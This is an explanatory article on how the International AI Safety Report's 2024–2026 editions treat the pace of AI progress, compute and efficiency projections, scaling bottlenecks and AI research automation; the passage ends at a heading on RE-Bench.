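# Pace of progress and AI research automation in the International AI Safety Report

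## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it is written

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs it. About 30 governments nominate experts to advise the chair, and the British government provides the secretariat. Five documents had appeared by December 2026. The three long ones, called editions, are an interim report from May 2024 and full reports from January 2025 and February 2026. The other two are shorter key updates from autumn 2025.

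All five editions deal with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, but not a program that only plays chess. Each edition has a section on how capabilities may develop over the following years. Experts disagree sharply about how fast AI could advance and whether it could speed up AI research, two of the questions the editions raise. How far readers can rely on the answers depends partly on who writes the text, who may change it and what evidence the rules allow.

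### The mandate and the rules

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a joint review of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) sets out the terms. The UK commissioned Bengio as chair and agreed to set up a secretariat, and a panel of country representatives would advise. The review would summarise the best existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

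Three months later the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure in detail. The UK government cited the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as an inspiration. The chair has the final say over the report's scope, writers and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, but a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024 over the tone of the interim report. The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Sources must be of high quality but need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves quickly.

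Governments can therefore advise but not veto. The first two editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any government that supported it. When the report makes a statement about the pace of AI progress, it is using wording that a team of researchers settled on after the governments' nominees had commented, not stating a position that 30 governments have adopted.

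The panel has changed a little over time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, joined the European Union and the United Nations as a nominating body for the January 2025 edition. The United States had a nominee in the first two editions, and a panel list that the UK government updated in July 2025 still included one, from the Department of Commerce. The United States is not among the 29 nominating countries listed in the February 2026 edition.

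### The five documents

The first document, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), took about six months and came out as an interim report in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It is by far the longest of the series, at nearly 300 pages according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to it. When the full report was published, the UK government (2025) said that Britain would keep the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. The secretariat's staff come from the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

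A yearly schedule soon proved too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained in their introduction to the First Key Update that significant changes in AI can come within months and sometimes weeks. That update covers capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, followed a month later. It covers safeguards and risk management and has little on the pace of progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then published the second full report, which the Indian government showcased at its AI Impact Summit.

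| Document | Date | Length | Contributors | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report | May 2024 | 90 pages before the references | 75 experts | – |
| Bengio, first full report | January 2025 | 229 pages before the references | 96 experts | 5 December 2024 |
| Bengio and colleagues, First Key Update | October 2025 | short update | 18 named writers, plus advisers | – |
| Bengio and colleagues, Second Key Update | November 2025 | short update | 13 named writers, plus advisers | – |
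| Bengio and colleagues, second full report | February 2026 | 156 pages before the references | over 100 experts | before December 2025 |

The contributor totals for each edition include the panel and the senior advisers as well as the writers. Just over 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition.

The last column matters because the evidence in each full report was about two months old on the day it came out. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, after the writing of the January 2025 report had stopped, so Bengio added a Chair's note about it.

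### Who writes, who reviews and what the rules leave out

The writers, led by the chair, collectively have full discretion over the content. For the February 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior scientific advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate.

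Companies had no such role at first. In a note to the interim report, Bengio explained that the team had intentionally excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. He also acknowledged that companies had been the main driver of recent advances, and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. The January 2025 edition lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among its industry reviewers, and OpenAI appears in the list for February 2026. Companies still do not write the report, but their absence in 2024 made it harder to assess whether AI was speeding up AI research, since they hold much of the relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues say one remaining evidence gap is that outsiders know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally.

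Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in compute and data, had staff in the writing group of all three editions, and its figures underlie the charts of training compute in the first and third. Some of the writers were therefore weighing their own organisation's estimates, which is hard to avoid in a small specialist field.

The rule that the report should synthesise existing research also limits its evidence. The writers cannot run an experiment to find out whether AI tools make AI researchers faster; they can only report what others have measured, and say so when nobody has. The February 2026 edition stretches the rule somewhat by including capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the OECD. The first two editions also leave aside the effects of regulation, though they acknowledge that it could change the pace of progress.

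### Terms for measuring progress

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Bengio's interim report illustrates the scale with PaLM, a Google language model trained on 6,144 chips for 50 days.

Scaling means improving models by using more compute and more data. The original Transformer of 2017, the design on which most current models are based, was trained on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2023 the largest training sets exceeded three trillion. Developers have been willing to pay for this because a model's errors in predicting the next token shrink by a predictable amount as compute and data grow. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, but they are patterns in past results and could fail at sizes that nobody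 has tried. They also can't be used to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

Inference scaling lets a trained model use more computation on each problem, which makes each answer more expensive. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replies at once answers with a sugar cube, while one that first writes out its reasoning considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean.

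Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. According to the interim report, the compute needed to reach a set level of performance in image classification fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute, so a developer with four times the compute and a method twice as efficient gets roughly the performance that eight times the compute would have given with the old method.

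These terms describe what goes into a model, whereas the time horizon describes its performance. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2025 the best systems had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. Time horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate, and preferably the same set of tasks.

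### The feedback loop and what could hold it back

AI research automation means using AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing AI. When the interim report appeared, developers were already using language models to pick out high-quality text for training other models. Under full automation, AI systems would propose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results.

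Automating AI research could create a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. For example, if a model finds a way to make training code run faster, the next model will be ready sooner and may be better at finding the next improvement.

Such a loop could make progress faster than past trends suggest, because those trends come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Extrapolating them assumes that research effort will keep growing much as it has. Human effort grows slowly because it takes years to train a researcher, while automated effort could grow as quickly as the models improve and the chips to run them become available.

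Suppose, with invented numbers, that human researchers need 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency and that each doubling makes research 25% faster. The second doubling then takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and the fourth 6.1, so four doublings take about 35 months instead of 48. If each doubling is also 25% harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 12 months. Whether the loop accelerates progress, sustains it or fades out depends on which effect is stronger.

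Experiments are one possible bottleneck. Pre-training, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months, and some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for training runs, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. A smarter AI would not speed it up further unless it found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller runs.

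Compute is another constraint. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for the bulk of AI companies' spending on compute, so new ideas already compete for chips. Ten times as many ideas would produce much less than ten times as much progress if the chips could test only as many as before. Companies cannot quickly fix this by spending more, because a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. But a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute the next experiment needs, and a better researcher, human or artificial, wastes fewer experiments. The loop might therefore ease its own compute constraint, though by how much is an empirical question. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged the empirical understanding of such loops to be minimal. The two major uncertainties they singled out were how much human oversight automated research will need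 and whether the slowness of large experiments could limit any acceleration.

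## The May 2024 interim report

The interim report devotes a five-page section, "Capability progress in coming years", to the pace of AI progress. Its main finding is that experts disagreed, even about the near future. Some thought general-purpose AI could advance slowly, some rapidly and some extremely rapidly. Bengio did not rank these possibilities, explaining that researchers had no agreed method for predicting the pace.

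### The three speeds

In the executive summary, Bengio put the disagreement more sharply. Some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely", while others considered extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". Someone can think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome and still accept that extremely rapid progress is possible. Only the experts who considered extremely rapid progress likely directly disagreed with the first group, and the summary does not indicate how many experts held each view.

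The interim report did not define the speeds. It came closest in a chapter on jobs, which reported some support for the possibility of extremely rapid advances, including systems that match or surpass human experts at almost any cognitive task. It gave no date for these advances.

Progress could still be fast after a slowdown, because it had been fast in the recent past. In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or count to ten. By early 2024 the leading models could hold a conversation, write short programs and score highly in university entrance exams. On some measures, progress had often exceeded AI experts' expectations, which is a reason to be cautious about any expert forecast.

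### Whether scaling is enough

Much of the disagreement was about whether scaling up compute and data, along with refining existing techniques, would be enough for rapid progress, or whether new research breakthroughs would be needed. Both sides interpreted the same evidence differently.

Researchers who believed in scaling pointed to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Scores had risen consistently as developers used more compute and data, and these researchers took the rise to show real gains in understanding and reasoning. If they were right, substantially more compute, perhaps with some moderate conceptual innovations, could lead to systems that perform most cognitive tasks at a broadly human level or better. Bengio supported this view with a citation to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper. He was its first author, and his co-authors included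 the interim report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and four of the report's senior advisers. The chair was therefore summarising a dispute in which he had taken a side, though he gave the sceptics more space and cited more sources for them.

The sceptics argued that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind current general-purpose AI, lacks crucial components of intelligence. They thought such systems could not reason about cause and effect, form abstractions from a few examples or use common sense, and that they lacked flexible world models, which are internal pictures of how the world works used to predict what will happen next. On this view, a larger model of the same kind would have the same gaps, and closing them might take a conceptual breakthrough. Breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, and developers might be slow to apply one at scale because their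 infrastructure and working habits suit existing methods, so human-level AI could be many years away.

Some weaknesses that the interim report describes in 2024 models support the sceptics. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany will not automatically be able to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Some models had accidentally trained on the answers to benchmarks, so their high scores partly reflected memorisation. The field had also produced few major conceptual advances since the Transformer in 2017, and no rival design had consistently beaten it. This fits the claim that breakthroughs are rare, but it also shows how much progress developers had made without one.

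The sceptical sources vary in how well they apply to the models of 2024. *The Book of Why*, by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, and a 2018 address by Yann LeCun predate GPT-3. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Why AI is harder than we think* came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. But Mitchell and colleagues tested GPT-4 on abstraction and reasoning in 2023, so that work is harder to dismiss as outdated.

One of the report's examples fits neither side neatly, because performance improved without a larger model or a breakthrough. GPT-4 at first scored 42.5% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems. Other researchers then raised the score to 84.3%, close to that of expert humans, by having GPT-4 write code and check its own answers.

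Researchers also disagreed about whether anyone could predict which abilities scaling would bring. Some abilities, such as adding large numbers step by step, seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. If abilities arise this way, the missing kinds of reasoning might appear without warning, or never. Other researchers found that some of these jumps look gradual on a more continuous measure, such as one that gives partial credit. Larger models also did worse on a few tasks. For example, when asked to complete a common phrase with a new ending, they were more likely to repeat the memorised ending, although some trends of this sort may reverse in much larger models.

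Bengio remarked that the two positions were not necessarily incompatible. Current systems reasoned less well than most people, but each generation improved on the last, and many researchers were trying to add deliberate, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to act autonomously. On two difficult benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help), accuracy rose 2.2-fold and 7.1-fold within a few months, though from a low base. The two sides' descriptions of current systems could both be accurate, but they still disagreed about whether existing methods would keep delivering such gains or would stall until someone found a new idea.

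### The growth rates and the projection for 2026

The interim report gave more precise figures for the resources that go into AI. The training compute of leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, their training datasets 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between 1.5-fold and threefold. If these trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023, using training methods 3 to 20 times as efficient.

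Three years of growth at the annual rates gives roughly these ranges:

| Input | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Bengio's projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 64x | 40x to 100x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | 3.4x to 27x | 3x to 20x |
| Training data | 2.5x | 16x | – |

Fourfold annual growth in compute gives a 64-fold increase over three years, well inside the projected range of 40 to 100. That range corresponds to annual growth of about 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold, so it allows for a modest error in the rate. The report is inconsistent about the starting point. The executive summary counts from models published in 2023, but the section on future progress counts from those "currently published", which in May 2024 left only about 2.6 years until the end of 2026. Fourfold annual growth over that period gives just under 40, close to the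 bottom of the range.

For efficiency, the lower figure matches and the upper one is a little low. The report also estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, three years would bring four and a half halvings, or a factor of about 23, which is closer to the upper figure.

Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so the projection implies 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as in 2023. Most of that range comes from efficiency, where the upper estimate is nearly seven times the lower one.

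The annual rates are less certain than they look. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, a trend researchers fitted to data going back to 2010. The interim report said there was too little data to tell whether the trend had changed in the 2020s. It illustrated the trend with a ten-billion-fold increase, from about 10¹⁵ operations for notable models in 2010 to 10²⁵ for a model called Inflection-2 in 2023. But that is nearly sixfold growth a year, because it compares an average for 2010 with the largest publicly reported figure for 2023. Fourfold growth over those 13 years would have been only about a 67-million-fold increase.

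The report's figures for data are also slightly inconsistent. Its headline growth rate is 2.5-fold a year, but the rise from two billion tokens in 2017 to three trillion in 2023 implies 3.4-fold a year, and its rule of thumb of tenfold every three years implies about 2.2-fold.

The starting point for compute is also uncertain. Bengio put the largest training runs of 2023 at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so growth of 40 to 100 times would bring those of late 2026 to between 2 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷. Yet the largest compute budget that any developer had made public, for Inflection-2, was a fifth of the 2023 figure, so the higher number must be an outside estimate. The writers warned that estimates for undisclosed models could be wrong by a factor of five, which is more than the 2.5-fold difference between the two growth figures.

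Even a perfect forecast of compute would not have shown which of the three speeds to expect, because the sceptics about scaling doubted that larger models would acquire the missing abilities, not that companies would build such models.

### What could slow scaling down

Experts also debated how long companies could keep increasing compute and data at these rates. The interim report discussed capital, data, energy and chips as possible bottlenecks.

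Compute was growing fourfold a year, while the amount of compute that a dollar buys was improving by only about 30% a year, so spending on the largest training runs had to rise about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2023 would be followed by one costing about $3 billion in 2026. Bengio reported that the big technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At fourfold growth, that would last between three and five years, so a lack of money was unlikely to prevent the 2026 projection from coming true. Scaling beyond that point would be harder to finance, though impressive new capabilities could persuade investors to pay for it.

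Data looked like a medium-term problem. Some researchers believed that a shortage of high-quality online text could slow scaling by 2030, and legal disputes over access could also restrict the supply. Developers could compensate in part by reusing data. Training a model on the same text four times is roughly as useful as training it on four times as much data, but further repetition helps less. With datasets growing 2.5-fold a year, this would delay a shortage by about 18 months, or less if leading developers were already repeating some of their data. Adding computer code to the training data improved performance on ordinary language tasks as much as doubling the language data would, which would delay a shortage by another nine months or so. Developers could also train on text generated by models. This synthetic data can fill gaps, but it may improve capabilities less than real data does,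 and some researchers worried that it would gradually amplify models' biases.

The energy problem was mainly one of supplying enough power to a single site. The interim report cited a projection that AI computation worldwide would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, about as much as Austria or Finland uses in a year. But the chips for a large training run probably have to sit close together, so a single site draws an immense amount of power, and upgrading a grid to supply it takes years. One company had recently bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. The report judged this enough for a training run with around 100 times the compute of GPT-4's, which is about the upper end of its projection for training compute in 2026. Continuing at the same pace for more than a few years would take more power. If the energy used by the largest run kept tripling every year, by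 the end of the decade one run would consume 90 terawatt-hours, over half of what all US data centres used in 2022.

Chips were already scarce. Factories had limited capacity, and the supply chain depended on specialised equipment and chemicals that are hard to produce in larger quantities. AI companies could keep scaling in the near term if they managed to buy a large share of all chips produced. Individual chips might improve more slowly later in the decade as transistors approach physical limits. The interim report predicted that this would matter little, because most of the growth in compute had come from using more chips rather than better ones.

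On these figures, none of the four bottlenecks clearly ruled out the projection for 2026, but a long continuation of the trend was much more doubtful. The interim report did not say which bottleneck would constrain the trend first.

### The paragraph on AI research automation

If scaling slowed, better algorithms might keep progress going. Efficiency in language modelling showed no sign of levelling off, but diminishing returns might set in soon, according to the interim report. Developers could also improve a model cheaply after its main training, for instance by teaching it to use software tools or by having it produce several answers and choosing the best. Many such techniques raised the score on a given benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that is worth one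 to two years of scaling, though only on the benchmark in question. Bengio added that a slowdown in scaling might also slow the search for better techniques of this kind.

The section closes with a four-sentence paragraph on AI research automation. Bengio wrote that general-purpose AI systems "might be deployed to automate and accelerate AI R&D". He gave no probability, date, or estimate of how large the acceleration could be.

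The report then lists ways AI was already helping with AI research. Specialised systems had helped to develop and improve algorithms. In one cited example, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) used a program that learns by trial and reward to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, an operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. AI researchers were also using language models to help with programming, write and improve prompts, select high-quality training data, and replace human-made data in fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine a model's behaviour.

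Two of these uses saved a lot of human work. Fine-tuning was usually the most labour-intensive part of training a model, and could require millions of pieces of human feedback, often from thousands of contract workers. Selecting good training data was also laborious. But each use helped researchers with only a single step, and the list does not include choosing a research question or running a project from start to finish. Elsewhere, the interim report described models' ability to form entirely new concepts as apparently limited, and found agents particularly unreliable at tasks with many steps.

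The interim report also had no measurement of how much time this assistance saved. Its chapter on jobs cited evidence that AI tools improve computer programming but did not connect this evidence to the speed of AI research.

In the paragraph's last sentence, Bengio concluded that as AI systems become more capable, their effect on algorithmic progress and engineering becomes harder to predict. He did not say that progress would speed up or describe a feedback loop. But the 2026 projection's range of 3 to 20 for efficiency extends a trend that human researchers had produced almost entirely by themselves. If AI began to do a large part of the work, efficiency could grow faster than that range allows.

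The interim report does not attach this caveat to the projection, and its executive summary does not mention AI research automation. Apart from the closing paragraph, the topic comes up mainly in the chapter on loss of control, in a list of capabilities that could raise the risk but were still limited.

### Ireland's objection

One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, had an objection printed at the end of the interim report. He found its general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of AI on society and the role of human rights assessments. He did not dispute any figure or forecast about the pace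 of progress.

Bengio printed the objection without a rebuttal, but parts of the report answer it. The executive summary and the conclusion both state that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that both very positive and very negative outcomes are possible. The conclusion lists education, medicine and scientific research among the most promising uses. The report's stated purpose is to identify risks, not to give a full account of the benefits, so it will contain more bad news than good. These passages therefore answer a charge of fatalism better than a complaint about tone. The section on future progress is not especially gloomy, since it treats a slowdown as seriously as rapid advance.

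Seoighe himself later gave much the same explanation in an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), saying that the focus had been on what could go wrong. He described his role as connecting Ireland's AI experts to the project, and said that in later drafts the team had dealt with Irish objections about human rights. He added that much of the disagreement had been about how quickly the risks might become real.

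## The January 2025 edition

The first full report returns to the pace of progress in the section "Capabilities in coming years", which is about 15 pages long, three times the length of its predecessor. Bengio kept the interim report's three speeds but made a stronger claim about them. In May 2024 he had reported that experts disagreed about which speed to expect, but in January 2025 he wrote that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, even in the coming months, and that expert opinion and the available evidence both support each possibility. He wrote that policymakers would need to account for all three and the risks of each.

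### Evidence for every speed

Bengio again did not define the speeds or give probabilities. If progress can only be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, one body of evidence cannot make all three more likely. So the claim can only mean that some findings point towards each speed, and that together they rule none of them out.

Most of the findings that pointed to rapid progress were a few months old. The best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix real problems in published software, rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. OpenAI's o1 model reached 94.8% on MATH, where general-purpose AI had scored around 5% in 2021.

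Other new results gave reasons for doubt. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. Two studies also found that error rates grew faster with the length of a problem than a constant error rate per step would predict. A model that gets each step wrong 5% of the time, for example, should solve about 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step problems. The faster growth in errors suggests that AI agents may struggle with long projects.

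Some news outlets were reporting at the time that scaling had stopped working. Bengio answered that nobody had scientifically established that the main scaling laws had broken down. He said the laws had held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute but might still fail at larger sizes.

It is unclear how a government should plan for three possible speeds of progress. Precautions designed for slow progress would come too late if progress were extremely rapid, while those designed for extremely rapid progress could prove unnecessary. Bengio pointed to risk management frameworks that activate safeguards only when capabilities and their associated risks increase. Such a framework does not need a forecast, but it does need reliable measurements, and he reported that good assessment data was scarce. Without such data, a government faces what he called the evidence dilemma, the choice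 between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

### The projections for 2026 and 2030

Bengio kept the interim report's growth rates for training data and training compute, with compute still growing fourfold a year. The energy used in training was growing threefold a year, which is consistent with chips becoming 1.3 times as efficient each year (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3). He put growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year, the top of the earlier range, and marked this rate as more uncertain than the others.

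He wrote that if recent trends continued, developers would train models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's most compute-intensive models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. The two projections are consistent with each other and with fourfold annual growth, which produces a hundredfold increase in about 3.3 years and a ten-thousandfold increase in 6.6. Counting from the autumn of 2023, those increases would be reached at the end of 2026 and in the spring of 2030.

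The interim report had projected a factor of 40 to 100 for 2026, so Bengio now gave only the top of that range. He did not explain the change. One source he cited for the trend put growth at four to five times a year, and fivefold annual growth would give a factor of 125 after three years.

The starting point is again a little unclear. The section's summary counts from the most compute-intensive models of 2023, while the body counts from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the interim report put the largest runs of 2023 at around 5 × 10²⁵. "10,000 times" therefore means either 2 × 10²⁹ or 5 × 10²⁹ operations, depending on the baseline. The difference is small relative to a ten-thousandfold increase, but it affects whether the projection fits under some of the estimated limits.

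Bengio projected that algorithmic efficiency would improve 27-fold by the end of 2026, which means tripling each year for three years. That rate is based on an eight-month halving time, which implies slightly less improvement. Multiplying 27 by 100 gives 2,700 times the effective compute of 2023, somewhat more than the top of the range the interim report implied.

Bengio wrote that it was unclear how such growth would translate into capabilities, or whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

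### What "likely feasible" rests on

The interim report discussed bottlenecks but did not estimate how far scaling could go. By January 2025 the writers could draw on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which estimates the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow by 2030. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, was also in the report's writing group. The last column of the table below divides each of the study's estimates by the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4.

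| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
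| Delays in moving data between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would likely be possible by 2030. But for power, chips and data, the low end of the estimated range falls short of that. "Likely feasible" was therefore a judgement about central estimates, and the trend would stop early if any one of the three came out near its low end.

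Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint to limit training runs. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A training run in 2030 that kept to the trend would use 5,000 times as much compute. By then chips should be about four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic should save another factor of two, and runs should last three times as long, which spreads out the demand. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts on average.

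Bengio gave a lower figure of 1 to 5 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. Epoch AI thought a single site could supply that much, but a run that continued the trend would need more, so a company would probably have to train one model at several sites. Epoch AI estimated that US data centres could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and that about 60 of the 90 would serve other purposes, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the run would need.

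These assumptions also make the energy problem look smaller than it did in the interim report. A training run drawing six gigawatts for 216 days, three times as long as Llama's training, would use about 31 terawatt-hours. Extending the tripling of energy use to the end of the decade had given 90 terawatt-hours.

Chip supply depended mainly on factories for advanced packaging and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Bengio wrote that production could support training with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's central estimate in the study's summary is about 45,000 times, which is still well above the trend.

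Running out of training data had looked like a medium-term problem in May 2024, and Bengio still expected demand to exhaust the text people have written online by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and that images, video and audio could triple the data available for training. These estimates are very uncertain because it is hard to know how much training on one kind of data teaches a model about another.

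The limit on moving data between chips was new to the series. Training passes each batch of examples forwards and backwards through a model's layers, one at a time, and the chips lose a little time at every step waiting for each other. Larger models need more of these steps. Developers can compensate by processing more examples at once, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from the extra examples. This caps how much training fits into a given number of months, however many chips a company owns. Bengio put the cap at between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute, also drawing on a second Epoch AI analysis. The trend would reach the bottom of that range in 2030. He noted that new techniques or simple workarounds might raise the cap.

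The physical limits don't determine whether companies will pay for larger training runs. If costs keep tripling each year, the rate given in the interim report, the largest run would cost about $220 billion in 2030. Epoch AI also wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars, but its study didn't cover whether companies would invest that much. Bengio therefore wrote that feasibility depends on investment and policy decisions.

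He wrote that it was "more likely" that the current pace of scaling would become infeasible after the 2020s, because of bottlenecks in data, chip production, capital and local energy supply. This could mean that the pace will probably become infeasible then, or only that this is more likely after 2030 than before. The arithmetic supports at least the weaker reading, since five more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by another 1,000, to about 2 × 10³² operations. That equals or exceeds every upper limit in the table, although those limits apply to 2030 and some would rise with further construction.

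Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from 2025, still treated scaling to the end of the decade as feasible. It also said that substantial automation of AI research could break the trend.

### The new role of inference scaling

The largest technical change since the interim report was that developers had found another way to use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. It scored high enough on a US mathematics competition to qualify for the national olympiad, and matched PhD-holding experts on a set of difficult science questions.

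Two studies found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute a model uses on each problem, so each tenfold increase in compute yields roughly the same improvement. For example, if ten times the compute raised a score by five points, a hundred times the compute would raise it by ten. Inference scaling therefore has diminishing returns, similar to those of training compute. Its advantage is that developers can apply it to an existing model and use the extra compute only on problems that justify the expense.

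Bengio described inference scaling as potentially more effective than scaling up training, and as an alternative if the returns from training diminish. Inference scaling weakened the sceptics' case that progress would need a conceptual breakthrough if larger models stopped improving, because by January 2025 companies could scale inference instead, at least for mathematics, science and programming.

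It also made the compute projections less informative. The projection of "100 times by the end of 2026" covers only training compute. Models could improve faster than that figure suggests if they also use far more compute to answer, and Bengio noted that total compute use might therefore grow more than projected.

Expense was a drawback, but prices were falling quickly. Generating a million words with GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022. A year later, an equally capable model did it for almost $1, so a model could write about 25 times as much reasoning for the same money.

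A further limit comes from how o1 learned to reason. According to Bengio, it improved largely by training on its own chains of thought, both successful and unsuccessful. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. He considered it unclear whether such methods would work where checking is slow, as in medical research, where an experiment can take months or years. AI research lies between these cases. A program can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a training method works at the largest scale may require an extremely expensive experiment.

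### AI applied to AI development

The January 2025 edition covers AI research automation under its own heading, with a chart and a longer paragraph than the interim report's. The paragraph begins with the claim that developers were increasingly using general-purpose AI to automate and accelerate AI research and development, and that the effects on the pace of progress were "understudied".

The January 2025 edition lists the uses of AI in AI research that appeared in the interim report, from programming to selecting training data. It adds designing AI chips, choosing training settings, and proposing new research ideas. The last is the most significant addition because it concerns what to investigate, but the systems that proposed ideas were prototypes, and the edition does not report that any of their ideas had improved a leading model.

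"Understudied" is a fair description. The paragraph does not estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research or describe a feedback loop. The report's chapter on current capabilities contains some relevant evidence but does not connect it to the question. Studies of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, had found productivity gains of 8% to 56%, with inexperienced programmers generally benefiting more. In a 2024 survey, 63% of professional developers used AI tools in their work, up from 44% a year earlier.

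If programming takes up half of an AI research project and nothing else speeds up, an 8% gain in programming would make the whole project about 4% faster, and a 56% gain would make it about 22% faster. These rough estimates could be too high, because most AI researchers are not beginners, or too low, because AI was also helping with data and feedback. Either speedup would be small compared with the threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency.

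Bengio gave one reason to concentrate on engineering, which is that it takes up the largest share of time in AI research and development. He cited interviews with AI researchers that Epoch AI published in 2024. If engineering does take up the most time, agents that can do it matter a great deal even if they never have an original idea. The edition's best evidence is about whether agents could do this work.

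### RE-Bench: agents against engineers

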